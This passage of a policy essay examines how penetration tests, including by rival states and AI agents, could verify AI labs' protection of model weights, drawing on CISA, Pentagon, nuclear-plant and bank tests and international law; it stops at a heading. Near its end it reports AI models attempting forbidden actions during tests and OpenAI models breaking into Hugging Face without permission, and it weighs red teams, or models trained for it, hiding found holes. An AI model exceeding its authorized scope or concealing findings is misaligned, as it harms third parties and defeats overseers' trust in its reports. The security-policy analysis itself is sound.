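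CISA's most recent advisory, from August 2026, describes something close to a controlled experiment. Its red team attacked two organizations at the same time with nearly identical methods (WaterISAC, *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026). At the first, a government services organization, the team broke into several workstations and spread from there, and the security center never flagged it (Bennet, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, 2026). The second, a water utility, caught the first intrusion and cut off the affected machines within minutes. The red team then had to be given access to continue, and the utility caught part of what it did next.

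*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the red team took full control of both organizations' networks and got into their cloud systems. One organization had stopped the red team until it received help, while the other learned of the attack only when CISA told it. A pass-or-fail test would have given both the same grade.

| Test | How far the red team got | What the defenders noticed |
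|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organization, 2022 | Wide access, but not the sensitive systems described above | Nothing |
| Federal agency, 2023 | Full control, then a partner organization | Scattered signs, which never led to a proper response |
| Infrastructure organization, published 2024 | Full control | Early traces, but they acted too slowly |
| Government services organization, published 2026 | Full control | Nothing |
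| Water utility, published 2026 | Full control, from a granted foothold | The first intrusion and part of the rest |

This table is not a sound basis for estimating a success rate. CISA chooses which tests to write up and does so to teach other organizations, so it is less likely to publish a test in which the red team got nowhere. Four of the five organizations had asked for the test, which may mean they were more careful than average or more worried. None of them guards anything like a frontier model's weights. The five cases do show that a competent team with a few months can take over a respectable organization using ordinary techniques, and that the defenders' own impression of how well they are doing is nearly worthless as evidence.

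### The Pentagon's red teams

The American military is more comparable to a lab that expects attacks by foreign states. Its test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has assessed the cyber defenses of military commands since 2003, mostly during large exercises. The office supported more than 70 assessment events in fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The detailed results are classified and the office publishes no success rate, but its annual reports show a trend.

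The trend favors the defenders. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that as early as 2018 the red teams were sometimes finding it harder to get in. By 2023 most of the commands the office assessed had effective defenses at the edge of their networks and were stopping more attacks than before. But according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, red teams that got past the edge were generally successful from then on, and a persistent adversary will very probably get through any outer defense, given enough time. In the 2025 report the office again observed that red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access.

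The red teams were weakening over part of the same period. In 2023 DOT&E complained that they had lost many of their experienced operators over several years and that replacing them would take many more. A red team may fail more often because defenses have improved or because it has lost its best people. DOT&E, which has seen the classified details, credits the defenses with real improvement. An outsider can't separate the two causes, and neither could a verifying state if all it had was the tested state's word that its own red team kept failing.

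The office has also said, year after year, that its red teams fall short of the states they imitate:

- In 2018 it found a gap between the red teams' abilities and those of advanced state attackers. The defenses were improving, but not faster than foreign attackers' capabilities.
- In 2021 it described the teams as stretched thin by high demand, in DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*.
- In 2022 DOT&E still called the military's ability to test itself against imitation state attackers limited, because of persistent shortages of people and money.
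- In 2025 it asked for more resources to increase both what the teams could do and how often they could do it.

These complaints should be discounted somewhat because they come from an office that wants a larger budget for red teams. But the United States spends more on its military than any other country, and its own test office thinks its red teams can't match a major power. It therefore seems right to assume a test power well below 1 for most red teams.

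A typical exercise or test lasts only one or two weeks, which is part of the problem. DOT&E has therefore built up "persistent cyberspace operations", in which a red team stays on the military's networks for much longer, looks around quietly, and hands over the access it has gained to the team that attacks during the exercise. In 2023 DOT&E reported that these longer campaigns turn up subtler weaknesses that might otherwise go undetected. It ran six of them in the 2025 fiscal year. CISA's tests also suggest that time is a limit, since its 2022 team had a workable plan but ran out of time.

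Commanders who host exercises limit what a red team may do. In 2025 they allowed controlled, low-impact effects and were cautious about anything that might disrupt training. An earlier Pentagon report, covered by Federal News Network, found that they seldom let attackers go as far as an advanced adversary would in a conflict. These limits matter a great deal when testing whether a command can keep fighting while its computers fail, but less when testing defenses against the theft of model weights, because a thief does not want to disrupt anything.

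Limits on testing the cloud would matter more. In 2023 DOT&E reported that the military could not independently test the commercial clouds that held some of its classified data, because the companies that own them gave it only limited access, even though the government had contracts with them and a law supporting such tests. If a lab keeps its weights on rented machines, a foreign government would need permission from the machines' owner as well as the lab, and would presumably find the owner's permission harder to get than the US military did.

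In 2025 the office also sponsored nine missions in which a team tried to get physical access to secure facilities. The testers found weaknesses at several sites that would have let an intruder go on to attack the computers. A purely remote test of a lab would not cover this route.

### Banks

Banks have been through more of these tests than almost any other private companies. Under Britain's CBEST scheme, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, specialist firms attack the live systems of important financial companies, using the methods of real criminal and state hackers. The regulators publish the recurring weaknesses but not how many companies kept the attackers out. The weaknesses are mostly familiar ones, such as poor passwords, staff with more access than they need, and slow detection.

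The bank tests don't provide a success rate either. They are useful mainly because they show that a company can let hired attackers target systems its customers depend on, and that regulators can repeat such tests for a decade without causing a disaster. But these attackers have strong commercial reasons to act responsibly.

### Mock armed attacks on nuclear plants

The best published statistics come from a quite different sort of test, the mock armed assaults that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages on each commercial nuclear power plant every three years. NRC inspectors first walk the site, study the guards' positions and play through attacks on a model of the plant. They then design attacks on the plant's weak points with help from active-duty special forces. A mock adversary force, using simulated weapons and explosives, tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment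 to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One set of guards takes part while a second set continues to protect the plant.

The guards usually win these exercises. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 in 2025, including some at a facility that handles weapons-usable uranium. The guards defended the site effectively in 30 and failed in two. In the other, they saved the plant but lost some of the equipment they were protecting. In 2023, the NRC counted 33 effective defenses in 35 exercises, with one failure and one unclear result. The guards failed eight times from 2018 to 2025. If the other years had about as many exercises as these two, the attackers won roughly 3% of the time.

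American airport screeners reportedly missed mock explosives or banned weapons in 95% of tests, while nuclear guards failed in one exercise out of 23 at about the same time, as Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* pointed out. The gap is probably due to differences in the tests rather than the guards being so much better at their work. Nuclear guards know that an attack is coming because their plant has to field two sets of guards that day, whereas a screener who handles thousands of bags doesn't know which one belongs to a tester.

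The nuclear exercises also fix the strength of the attacker. The NRC defines a design-basis threat, a set of attackers, equipment and tactics that every plant must be able to defeat, and the mock force stays within it. A plant's victory is meaningful because the claim being tested has clear conditions, much as Herley recommended for computer security. But it is evidence only about attackers of that strength. A government could likewise report a 97% success rate for its AI labs by choosing a weak enough attacker.

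A computer network is also harder to defend than a fenced site, where the guards know roughly what the attackers want and where they have to go, and are unlikely to miss an armed attack. The NRC's other inspections hint at how much this matters. Of the 61 security findings at nuclear power plants in 2025, 41 concerned cybersecurity, though almost all the findings were minor.

When a plant loses an exercise, the attackers have in principle shown that they could cause a release of radiation. Yet all eight failures led to a "green" finding, the NRC's label for very low safety or security significance. There may be good reasons for each finding, such as a defect that the plant could fix at once, but the details are secret. Two rival governments would be unlikely to let the tested side rate the seriousness of its own failures in this way.

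Congress ordered these exercises after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but they may not continue in their present form. From 2029, the NRC plans to watch a single exercise that each plant runs for itself. The NRC says the new design will focus on plants finding their own deficiencies and will reduce unnecessary burdens. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared the new arrangement to professional wrestling and said it creates a conflict of interest, in the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). Lyman also said the industry had been pushing for the change for years. AI labs would have the same incentive to push for weaker tests, and their own government might well take their side against a foreign tester.

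### Has a failed attack ever been followed by a real one?

No published study seems to have followed organizations that passed a penetration test to see how many were later broken into, which would be the obvious way to learn how much passing shows about security. There also seems to be no clear published case of a network that kept out a serious red team and was later breached by a real intruder using a similar route.

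That offers little reassurance. CISA withholds the names of the organizations it tests, so outsiders can't match them with later breaches. The Pentagon's results are classified, and the bank results are anonymous. The federal agency's case also showed that intruders can go unnoticed for months, so some of the breaches that would settle the matter are probably still undiscovered.

The closest example is from Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. Its guards did suspiciously well in a mock assault in 2003, and the Department of Energy's inspector general later found that some of them had seen the attack plans beforehand. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. Nine years and many changes separate the two events, so the mock assault hardly predicted the break-in.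 But it does show that a failed attack can be worthless as evidence, however skilled the attackers are, if the defenders know the plan.

Nobody has checked any red team's test power against real attacks, so two governments that disagree about it can argue only from analogies.

### Foreign teams by invitation

All of these tests were domestic. Countries have less often let another country's specialists work on their sensitive systems, and those cases fall short of the proposal in different ways.

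The largest program belongs to US Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations in computer networks. Since 2018 it has sent teams abroad, at the invitation of partner governments, to search their networks for intruders. It calls these missions hunt forward operations. One team worked in Ukraine in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and another went to Albania after Iranian hackers had disrupted government services there. The host government gets help, and Cyber Command learns about adversaries' tools before encountering them on American networks.

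Hunt forward teams see much of the live government networks they work on, so their operations show that a sovereign state will sometimes give a foreign military that much access. But the teams look for a third party's hackers and don't try to break in, so their work is closer to the separate search for an existing intruder than to a penetration test. The hosts are also friendly with the United States and share an adversary with it. Ukraine's reasons for admitting American specialists in 2021 would not have led it to admit Russian ones.

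Allies sometimes agree to simulate attacks on each other's equipment. According to DOT&E, the United States and Canada arranged in writing for an American research aircraft, fitted with devices that imitate anti-ship missiles, to make simulated attacks on Canadian warships at sea and test their electronic defenses. In this arrangement, a foreign military plays the attacker against ships in service. Unlike a penetration test of an AI lab, though, a simulated missile attack carries no risk that the attacker will copy files, and Canada has little to fear from the American navy.

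Taiwan came closer to the proposal in November 2019, when it held a five-day cyber exercise with the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy. Teams from several friendly countries attacked and Taiwanese teams defended. It is unclear how much the foreign teams attacked live government systems rather than replicas built for the exercise. If they did attack live systems, the exercise would be the best existing precedent for a foreign red team, though only for one from a friendly country.

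The closest example of cooperation between rivals comes from nuclear security. From 1994, American weapons laboratories worked with Russian institutes to protect plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which the collapse of the Soviet Union had left poorly guarded. The Americans paid for fences, detectors and accounting systems, visited sites to check that the equipment was in place, and helped train Russian staff to find weaknesses themselves. Russia kept them out of some of its most sensitive buildings. It ended most of the joint work at the end of 2014, after relations broke down over Ukraine.

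American and Chinese weapons scientists began a similar but much smaller exchange in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 they demonstrated protective equipment together at an institute in Beijing. The exchange stopped soon afterward, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American nuclear weapons secrets, although the accusations went far beyond the exchange. The two countries later resumed work on civilian nuclear security and held another demonstration in 2005.

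The Chinese case is probably the most relevant warning for a scheme to test AI labs. The same two countries shared an interest in keeping dangerous material from third parties, but a dispute about spying ended contacts that were much less intrusive than a penetration test. They returned to the subject within a few years because they still shared that interest.

The boldest precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. So each country let the other bring instruments to its test site. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans put a cable in a hole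 near the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The experience helped the two countries write new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

In this exchange, military rivals visited some of each other's most secret sites. It worked partly because the visitors needed only one number, and the later rules let the host prevent the cables from picking up anything else about the weapon. A red team can't limit what it sees in this way, because it finds its way into a network by looking at whatever it can reach, and much of that will have nothing to do with the test.

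| Case | Were the visitors rivals? | Did they attack? | What they worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt forward operations | No | No, they searched for intruders | Live government networks |
| American aircraft and Canadian warships | No | Yes, in simulation | Ships in service |
| Taiwan, 2019 | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Nuclear security work with Russia and China | Yes | No, they advised and equipped | Nuclear sites and institutes |
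| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yes | No, they measured | Nuclear test explosions |

There is no public record of a rival's team attacking live systems with permission. A secret test is possible, but a government would have little reason to run one without announcing it, since the announcement is what would reassure others. In the cases in the table, rivals took measurements or gave help, and friendly teams carried out the attacks. Nobody therefore knows how a lab's defenders or their government would react to discovering a rival's authorized hackers in the lab's systems.

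## Choosing the attackers: how close a test comes to a top-tier attacker

A failed attack is stronger evidence of a lab's security when the red team closely resembles the attacker it stands in for. The attacker that matters most to an AI lab is a leading intelligence service with a thousand people and up to a billion dollars. No test comes near that attacker's capability, but some parts of the gap are much easier to close than others.

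### What a red team lacks

Commercial red teams usually spend two to three months on a job, according to Mitch and colleagues, who checked several firms' websites. A top-priority state operation can last for years, and the difference in staff is even larger. Ten testers working for three months put in 30 person-months, while a thousand people working for three years put in 36,000, or 1,200 times as much. The thousandth person surely adds less than the tenth, so the gap in results is smaller than that ratio, but making the test a few months longer won't close it.

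A bigger budget doesn't close the gap with a top-tier attacker either, because a state has already paid for much of what it uses, while a contractor with $5 million starts more or less from scratch. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, according to leaked documents that RAND cites, and could use the same tools in many of them.

States also do things other than hacking. RAND lists 38 methods that could help someone steal model weights, including bribing employees, tampering with equipment before delivery and breaking into the building. The experts it consulted judged that eight of them are probably beyond everyone except state services. A permitted test could include some version of most of these methods:

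| Resource | What a top-tier attacker can do | What a permitted test could include |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Work for years and wait for mistakes | Several months, plus a granted foothold |
| Staff | Assign 1,000 people | A few dozen people, plus AI agents |
| Zero-days | Draw on a large stock | Real ones, if the verifying state will reveal them, or simulated ones |
| Insiders | Bribe, blackmail or plant employees | Employee accounts lent to the red team |
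| Supplies | Alter equipment or software before it arrives | A harmless altered part that the control team lets through |
| Physical entry | Break in and plant devices | Unarmed entry by agreed people at agreed sites |

Insiders are the hardest attackers to include in a test. For a lab that aims at SL3, RAND recommends giving an elite outside team an employee's login details, the system's design and source code, and any other access that would let it test more. This shows what a corrupt employee could take, but not how hard it would be to corrupt one. The verifying state can't reasonably find that out by offering bribes, because an employee who accepted would then be working for a foreign intelligence service. The lab could test its own employees' integrity, as RAND suggests for SL4, but the verifying state would have to trust the lab's account of the results.

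Tampering raises a similar problem. If the verifying state altered real products at the factory, some might end up with other customers, and the tested state could never be sure it had found every altered product. Physical entry is easier to arrange, though foreign agents trying to get past armed guards would be in some danger. The tested state's own specialists could attempt the entry instead, while the verifying state watched.

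A test that left out tampered supplies, physical entry and recruited insiders would cover only what experts already understand best. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about which attackers could carry out ordinary hacking, but disagreed widely about these other methods. Strong defenses against one kind of attack also don't make up for weak defenses against another, because a bribed engineer may still steal the weights from a lab that no hacker can get into.

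### An attack by the state that the lab fears most

Anyone who imitates a state's hackers has to guess at some of their methods. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier operations they knew about had never become public. A contractor who copies a state's known methods is therefore copying the methods used in operations that somebody noticed.

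Testing between rivals is especially attractive because nobody has to imitate the attacker. If Chinese hackers made a real attempt to steal an American lab's weights under an agreement and failed, the US government would have better evidence that China can't steal them than it would get from repeated failures by American contractors.

However, the test would have to be a real attempt, and Beijing would have a strong reason to hold back. Using a tool exposes it to the defender, who can record the network traffic and study it afterward. This seems to have happened to the Americans already. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that others have linked to China, had used versions of Equation Group tools at least a year before the originals leaked publicly. The Equation Group is widely believed to be part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Symantec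 thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from traffic it captured during an American attack.

Zero-days are probably the most painful tools to lose. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 of them and the code written to exploit them. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed only about 5.7% of a typical stock of zero-days.

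Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, also writing in 2017, used a different set of flaws and estimated a higher rate of rediscovery, 15% to 20% a year. Even at that rate, a state that keeps a zero-day secret can usually expect to still have it a year later. If it uses the flaw in a test and the defenders notice, it may lose years of access to the systems of everyone who runs the same product. It would no doubt prefer to use flaws that are about to expire anyway, but Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted how long a flaw would last.

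### What happens to a flaw after the test

Both governments have rules for handling flaws, but neither set would reassure a rival. In the United States, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a newly discovered flaw or keep it for spying and law enforcement. The process's charter, which the White House published in 2017, favors disclosure in most cases. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept back in earlier years, but it did not publish how many it was still keeping.

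If a Chinese red team used a zero-day against an American lab and the US government learned of it, American officials could have the vendor fix the flaw, and China would lose the use of it everywhere. They could also keep the flaw secret and use it against China.

An American team testing a Chinese lab would be in an even worse position. Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how this information also reaches the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. If the Chinese lab told a product's maker about a flaw the Americans had used, Chinese intelligence might have it within days.

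The Chinese rule could also get in the way of an honest test report. It forbids people from sharing details of an undisclosed flaw with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. If a Chinese red team got into an American lab through a flaw in the lab's firewall, it could tell the firewall's maker but apparently not the lab. The two governments would have to agree on an exception before the test began.

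The control team can test a lab against zero-days without revealing any by giving the red team whatever access a flaw in a particular product would provide and letting it continue from there. This fits RAND's advice that a lab should have independent layers of defense, each of which is believed to hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Its reviewers would test each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

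A simulated zero-day shows whether the lab could withstand an attacker who had a secret way through its firewall, even if the two sides don't know whether any attacker has one. Given how long zero-days last, it is reasonable to assume that a top-tier attacker has one for most widely used products. The tested state may still object that no real attacker has the simulated flaw, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on which products to treat as broken.

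### Who learns what from a failed attack

After a failed attack, the verifying state knows how hard it tried, but the tested state doesn't. In the worked example, the verifying state would put the chance that the lab is strong at 81% or 35%, depending on the power of its test. A tested state that couldn't tell which power was right would put that chance at 49% in both cases.

The verifying state will say it did its best whether or not it did, so asking it won't help much. The tested state can examine the tools its defenders caught, but if these were all ordinary, the red team may have held back its best tools or used them undetected.

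Neither state learns much from the tests about whether a third state could break in. This is a problem for the verifying state, which agreed to the arrangement mainly because it feared that someone else would steal from its rival's labs. If a first-rate service fails, weaker services that rely on the same methods will probably fail too. But a third state might make some of the lab's equipment or be able to threaten the family of a lab engineer, and a failed attack by a service without such advantages doesn't show that the lab could resist a state that has them.

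### Failing on purpose

A red team could also find a way in and report that it had failed. The verifying state's rival would then be more confident that the lab was secure, and the verifying state could use the same way in later to steal from the lab.

A reported failure is less reassuring if the red team might be hiding a success. Suppose that the red team's test has a power of 0.9, but that there is a 50% chance it would hide a successful break-in. For the tested state, the test's power is then only 0.45. A reported failure raises the chance that the lab is strong from 30% to about 44%, instead of to 81% if the red team were certain to report a success.

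The verifying state has more reason to hide a weakness that others are unlikely to find. If the lab has forgotten to install an update, criminals may soon find the same hole, and a state that fears theft by others should want the lab to fix it. Other people are unlikely to find a rare zero-day soon, so the state can reasonably hope to keep that way in for itself. We should therefore expect a rival's red team to be fairly honest about common weaknesses and least honest about those that only a top-tier attacker could exploit, which the lab is least able to find without help.

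The tested state could check for this by planting flaws, a method software engineers have long used to estimate how many errors their testers miss. It would build a copy of the network, leave ten weaknesses in it without telling the red team, and count how many the team reported. A team that reported two would be either weak or dishonest, while one that reported nine would have shown that it could find such weaknesses and was willing to report them. But the tested state can plant only the kinds of flaw it knows about, and a clever team would report all flaws of those kinds and withhold the rest.

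### States that want to keep a way in

A state may want a rival's lab to stay vulnerable so that it can sabotage the lab as well as steal from it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states can deter each other from trying to dominate the world through AI. If one state seemed close to succeeding, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

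They also wanted states to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. To meet both aims, labs would seem to need security that keeps out a criminal gang but not a rival superpower. A government that accepted this view would have little use for an agreement that required SL5. If it took part in testing, it would want its red team to report the holes that gangs could use and keep the others secret for use in sabotage.

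The two goals conflict only partly. A saboteur can attack a data center's power supply or cooling without getting near the weights, so a lab could guard its weights well and still be easy to disrupt. But good security would probably block much of the covert sabotage first, leaving a worried rival with overt attacks such as missile strikes.

Critics doubt that this sort of deterrence would work. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas these states would threaten to strike first to stop a research project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argued that states would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. They might miss a breakthrough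 that needed little computing power, or attack a project that posed no such threat.

Arnold's objection gives supporters of deterrence an unusual reason to favor penetration tests. A red team that spends months inside a lab's network will learn a lot about how advanced the lab is, whatever it learns about security, and the tested state will anticipate this.

### What AI agents change

AI agents can supply some of what a human red team lacks, especially staff and time. The best public evidence is the Zero Energy result, which the AI Security Institute announced on December 1, 2026. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, a test network, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reported. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11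 runs it finished. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its test networks. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which is trivial for a government.

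The test lacked security staff, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so, as Thesis9 points out, the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. But a state that builds its own models, or runs ones whose weights anyone can download, wouldn't have to keep such safeguards on, so switching them off makes the test a better guide to what states can do.

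A red team's ability to repeat cheap attacks doesn't by itself make a test powerful. In the completed runs, each model either got into Zero Energy every time or never did, so the institute would have learned most of the same things from just the first run or two.

The low price is more useful for adding variety. A verifying state could run several models from many starting points, against parts of the network that a human team would never get around to. It would run most of these attacks on a copy of the network, because defenders would probably notice hundreds of attacks on the live one. The copy would lack the real network's staff and some of its mistakes.

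AI agents may also make states less reluctant to use zero-days. Irregular's challenges involve finding new flaws, and GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium ones, twice the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the elite ones. A red team could use flaws its agents found during the test instead of its secret stock. If the tested state has access to the same models, the verifying state reveals very little by showing what its agents found.

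Existing stockpiles of zero-days are probably losing value as well. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old, and the company let software makers use the model to find and fix such flaws. Ablon and Bogart's figures date from when people had to find flaws by hand. If AI now finds them much faster, a state that hoards a zero-day can expect it to stay useful for less time, and so loses less by using it in a test.

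If AI agents do most of the work in a penetration test, a lab hardly needs a foreign government to run them, because it can attack its own systems with the same models every night. The verifying state would still want its own test, since it has no reason to trust the lab's report, but the lab would learn little from that test that it couldn't learn alone.

The two sides may also have unequal attackers. The Decoder reported that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, an easier test network. It compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on that network. If China's red team relied on models like GLM-5.2 while the American team used the best closed ones, the American team's failure to break into a Chinese lab would be stronger evidence of good security than the Chinese team's failure to break into an American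 one. China may have better models that it hasn't released.

### How long a pass lasts

A lab's success against AI agents goes out of date as models improve. One way to judge how fast this happens is to track the length of the hacking tasks that models can reliably complete on their own, measured by the time human experts would need. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have since exceeded even the faster trend.

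If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. A lab that had kept out agents capable of eight-hour tasks would face agents capable of 47-hour tasks a year later, or about 23-hour tasks at the slower rate.

In practice the change can be more abrupt. The institute was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A network like Zero Energy could therefore have gone from stopping every attack to stopping none in about four months, so an annual test would be too infrequent. The two states could agree to run the human part of the test once a year and repeat the AI part, which would be cheap, whenever a much stronger model appeared.

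The verifying state can roughly estimate when other attackers will catch up from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If a lab can withstand attacks that use today's best closed models, it can probably keep out criminals with downloaded models for the next several months. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. But it warned that this did not show whether future open models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

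### Comparing the candidates

A verifying state can choose among four kinds of attacker, or combine them.

| Attacker | Main strength | Can the tested state judge its effort? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | The best tools and the most experience | Hardly at all | It has the most to gain by hiding what it finds |
| Military red team | Practice at imitating other states | Partly | Few experienced people |
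| Contractor | A reputation that depends on success | Fairly well | Short tests and few secret tools |
| AI agents | Cheap, repeatable attacks | Best, if both sides know the model and see the logs | Weak on insiders and physical entry |

An intelligence service is the closest match to a top-tier attacker, and may well be one. It is also the worst choice of tester if the two sides want to agree on what a failed break-in means, because the service could keep any hole it found for its own use, and nobody outside it can tell how hard it tried.

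A military red team has less of a conflict of interest than an intelligence agency, though it may still share its findings with one. Mitch and colleagues note that some American government teams use classified intelligence to copy the methods of states such as China and Russia. These teams also have experience with the isolated networks that hold secrets, which will matter more as labs cut their own research systems off from the internet. An American team testing a Chinese lab could act like Russian hackers, which could help with the problem of third states. But this would show the Chinese government how much the US government knows about Russia's methods.

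Experienced government testers are in short supply. In early 2025 the US government ended contracts that supplied red-team staff to CISA, and one former tester said more than 100 people had lost their jobs. CISA replied that it had only cut duplicated work and that its red team was still operating. The agency has since published another red-team advisory, so it can evidently still do some of this work, but it would struggle to take on regular tests in China.

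Contractors want to succeed because success helps them win more customers. They would also have less use for a stolen model than a government. But a contractor's own government may be able to demand the findings, and some Chinese security firms already hack for the state. A firm from a third country that both sides trusted would be better, if one exists.

With AI agents, both sides can record which model attacked, its instructions, how much computing it used and everything it tried. The tested state can also run the same model on a practice network to see how strong it is. These checks make it harder for the attacking state to fail on purpose, though it could still train a model to ignore certain security holes. AI agents also follow rules less reliably than most human testers. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the AI Security Institute tested sometimes tried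 forbidden actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026.

A contractor or military team with AI agents seems the best choice. The control team could lend it employee accounts and simulated zero-days to make up for the recruited insiders and secret tools it lacks. Such a team would be weaker than an intelligence service trying its hardest, but the two governments would have a much better idea of how hard the team had tried.

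## Getting permission: the law of one state hacking another's companies

A foreign red team needs permission from the tested state's government, the lab, the companies whose computers the lab rents, and sometimes other countries. None of them can consent on behalf of the others.

### Consent between the two states

Lawyers disagree about whether international law forbids a state from hacking computers in another. The best-known guide is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO research center in Estonia. According to *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017), the experts unanimously agreed that a state breaks international law if it violates another's sovereignty. The British government has rejected that view since 2018, while the Chinese government insists on sovereignty over its networks. Under the manual, spying in peacetime does not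 in itself break international law, but the method used may.

Two states that agree on a test don't have to settle any of this. The manual lists consent among the circumstances that make an otherwise wrongful cyber operation lawful, based on the general law of state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on that subject in 2001, and courts and governments often rely on them even though they are not a treaty. Under Article 20 of the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* (International Law Commission, 2007), a state that validly consents to another state's act cannot treat the act as a wrong against it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent.

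Consent counts only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it, and who that is depends on the subject. Only the head of an embassy can let the local police into it. When Belgium sent troops to the newly independent Congo in 1960, there was a dispute over whether a regional authority could invite them or only the central government could. A foreign state also cannot rely on a signature that it knew, or should have known, was invalid. A letter from an agency that only evaluates AI models would be a poor basis for hacking a lab.

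The consent must also be free, clear and actually expressed, so a verifying state can't argue that the other state would have agreed if asked. Fraud can invalidate consent, so a government that passed off intelligence officers as employees of a security company might never have had valid permission.

Consent covers only what the state agreed to. The International Law Commission gives the example of a state that lets another's commercial aircraft fly over its territory, which doesn't make it lawful to fly troops over. But breaking a condition doesn't always cancel the consent. If visiting forces fail to pay the agreed rent for their base, they owe the money, but their presence is still lawful. A red team that copied the real weights instead of the flag would be like the troop flight, while delivering its report a week late would be more like failing to pay the rent. Many breaches would fall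 in between, so the agreement should state which ones end the permission.

The tested state can probably withdraw its consent partway through a test. In 2005 the International Court of Justice, ruling on Uganda's military presence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, held that the Congo could withdraw its consent to that presence without any particular formality. If a state had promised by treaty to allow tests, stopping one might break that promise, but a red team that carried on would probably still be hacking without consent. The red team's government would do better to complain about the broken promise than to continue the test.

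### Computers in other countries

One state's consent does not waive another state's rights. The Commission's example is a customs union that Germany and Austria planned in 1931. Germany had a duty to all the parties to the Treaty of Versailles to respect Austria's independence, so Austria's consent could not have made the union lawful with respect to the others.

Labs have the same problem because some of their computers are abroad. OpenAI, for instance, announced plans in 2025 for data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. If a Chinese red team had US permission to attack OpenAI and followed a connection to a server in Abu Dhabi, it would need the Emirates' permission as well. A realistic red team would also want to hide its origin by relaying attacks through rented servers, which may be in yet another country.

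The two states could put foreign systems off limits, but a real thief would then have a good reason to start there. They could ask the other countries for consent, but each request adds people who know about the test. For a first test, it seems best to exclude all systems abroad and count them as untested. This requires the red team to notice when it crosses a border, which is hard on a cloud network and harder for AI agents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without its permission.

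### American law on hacking

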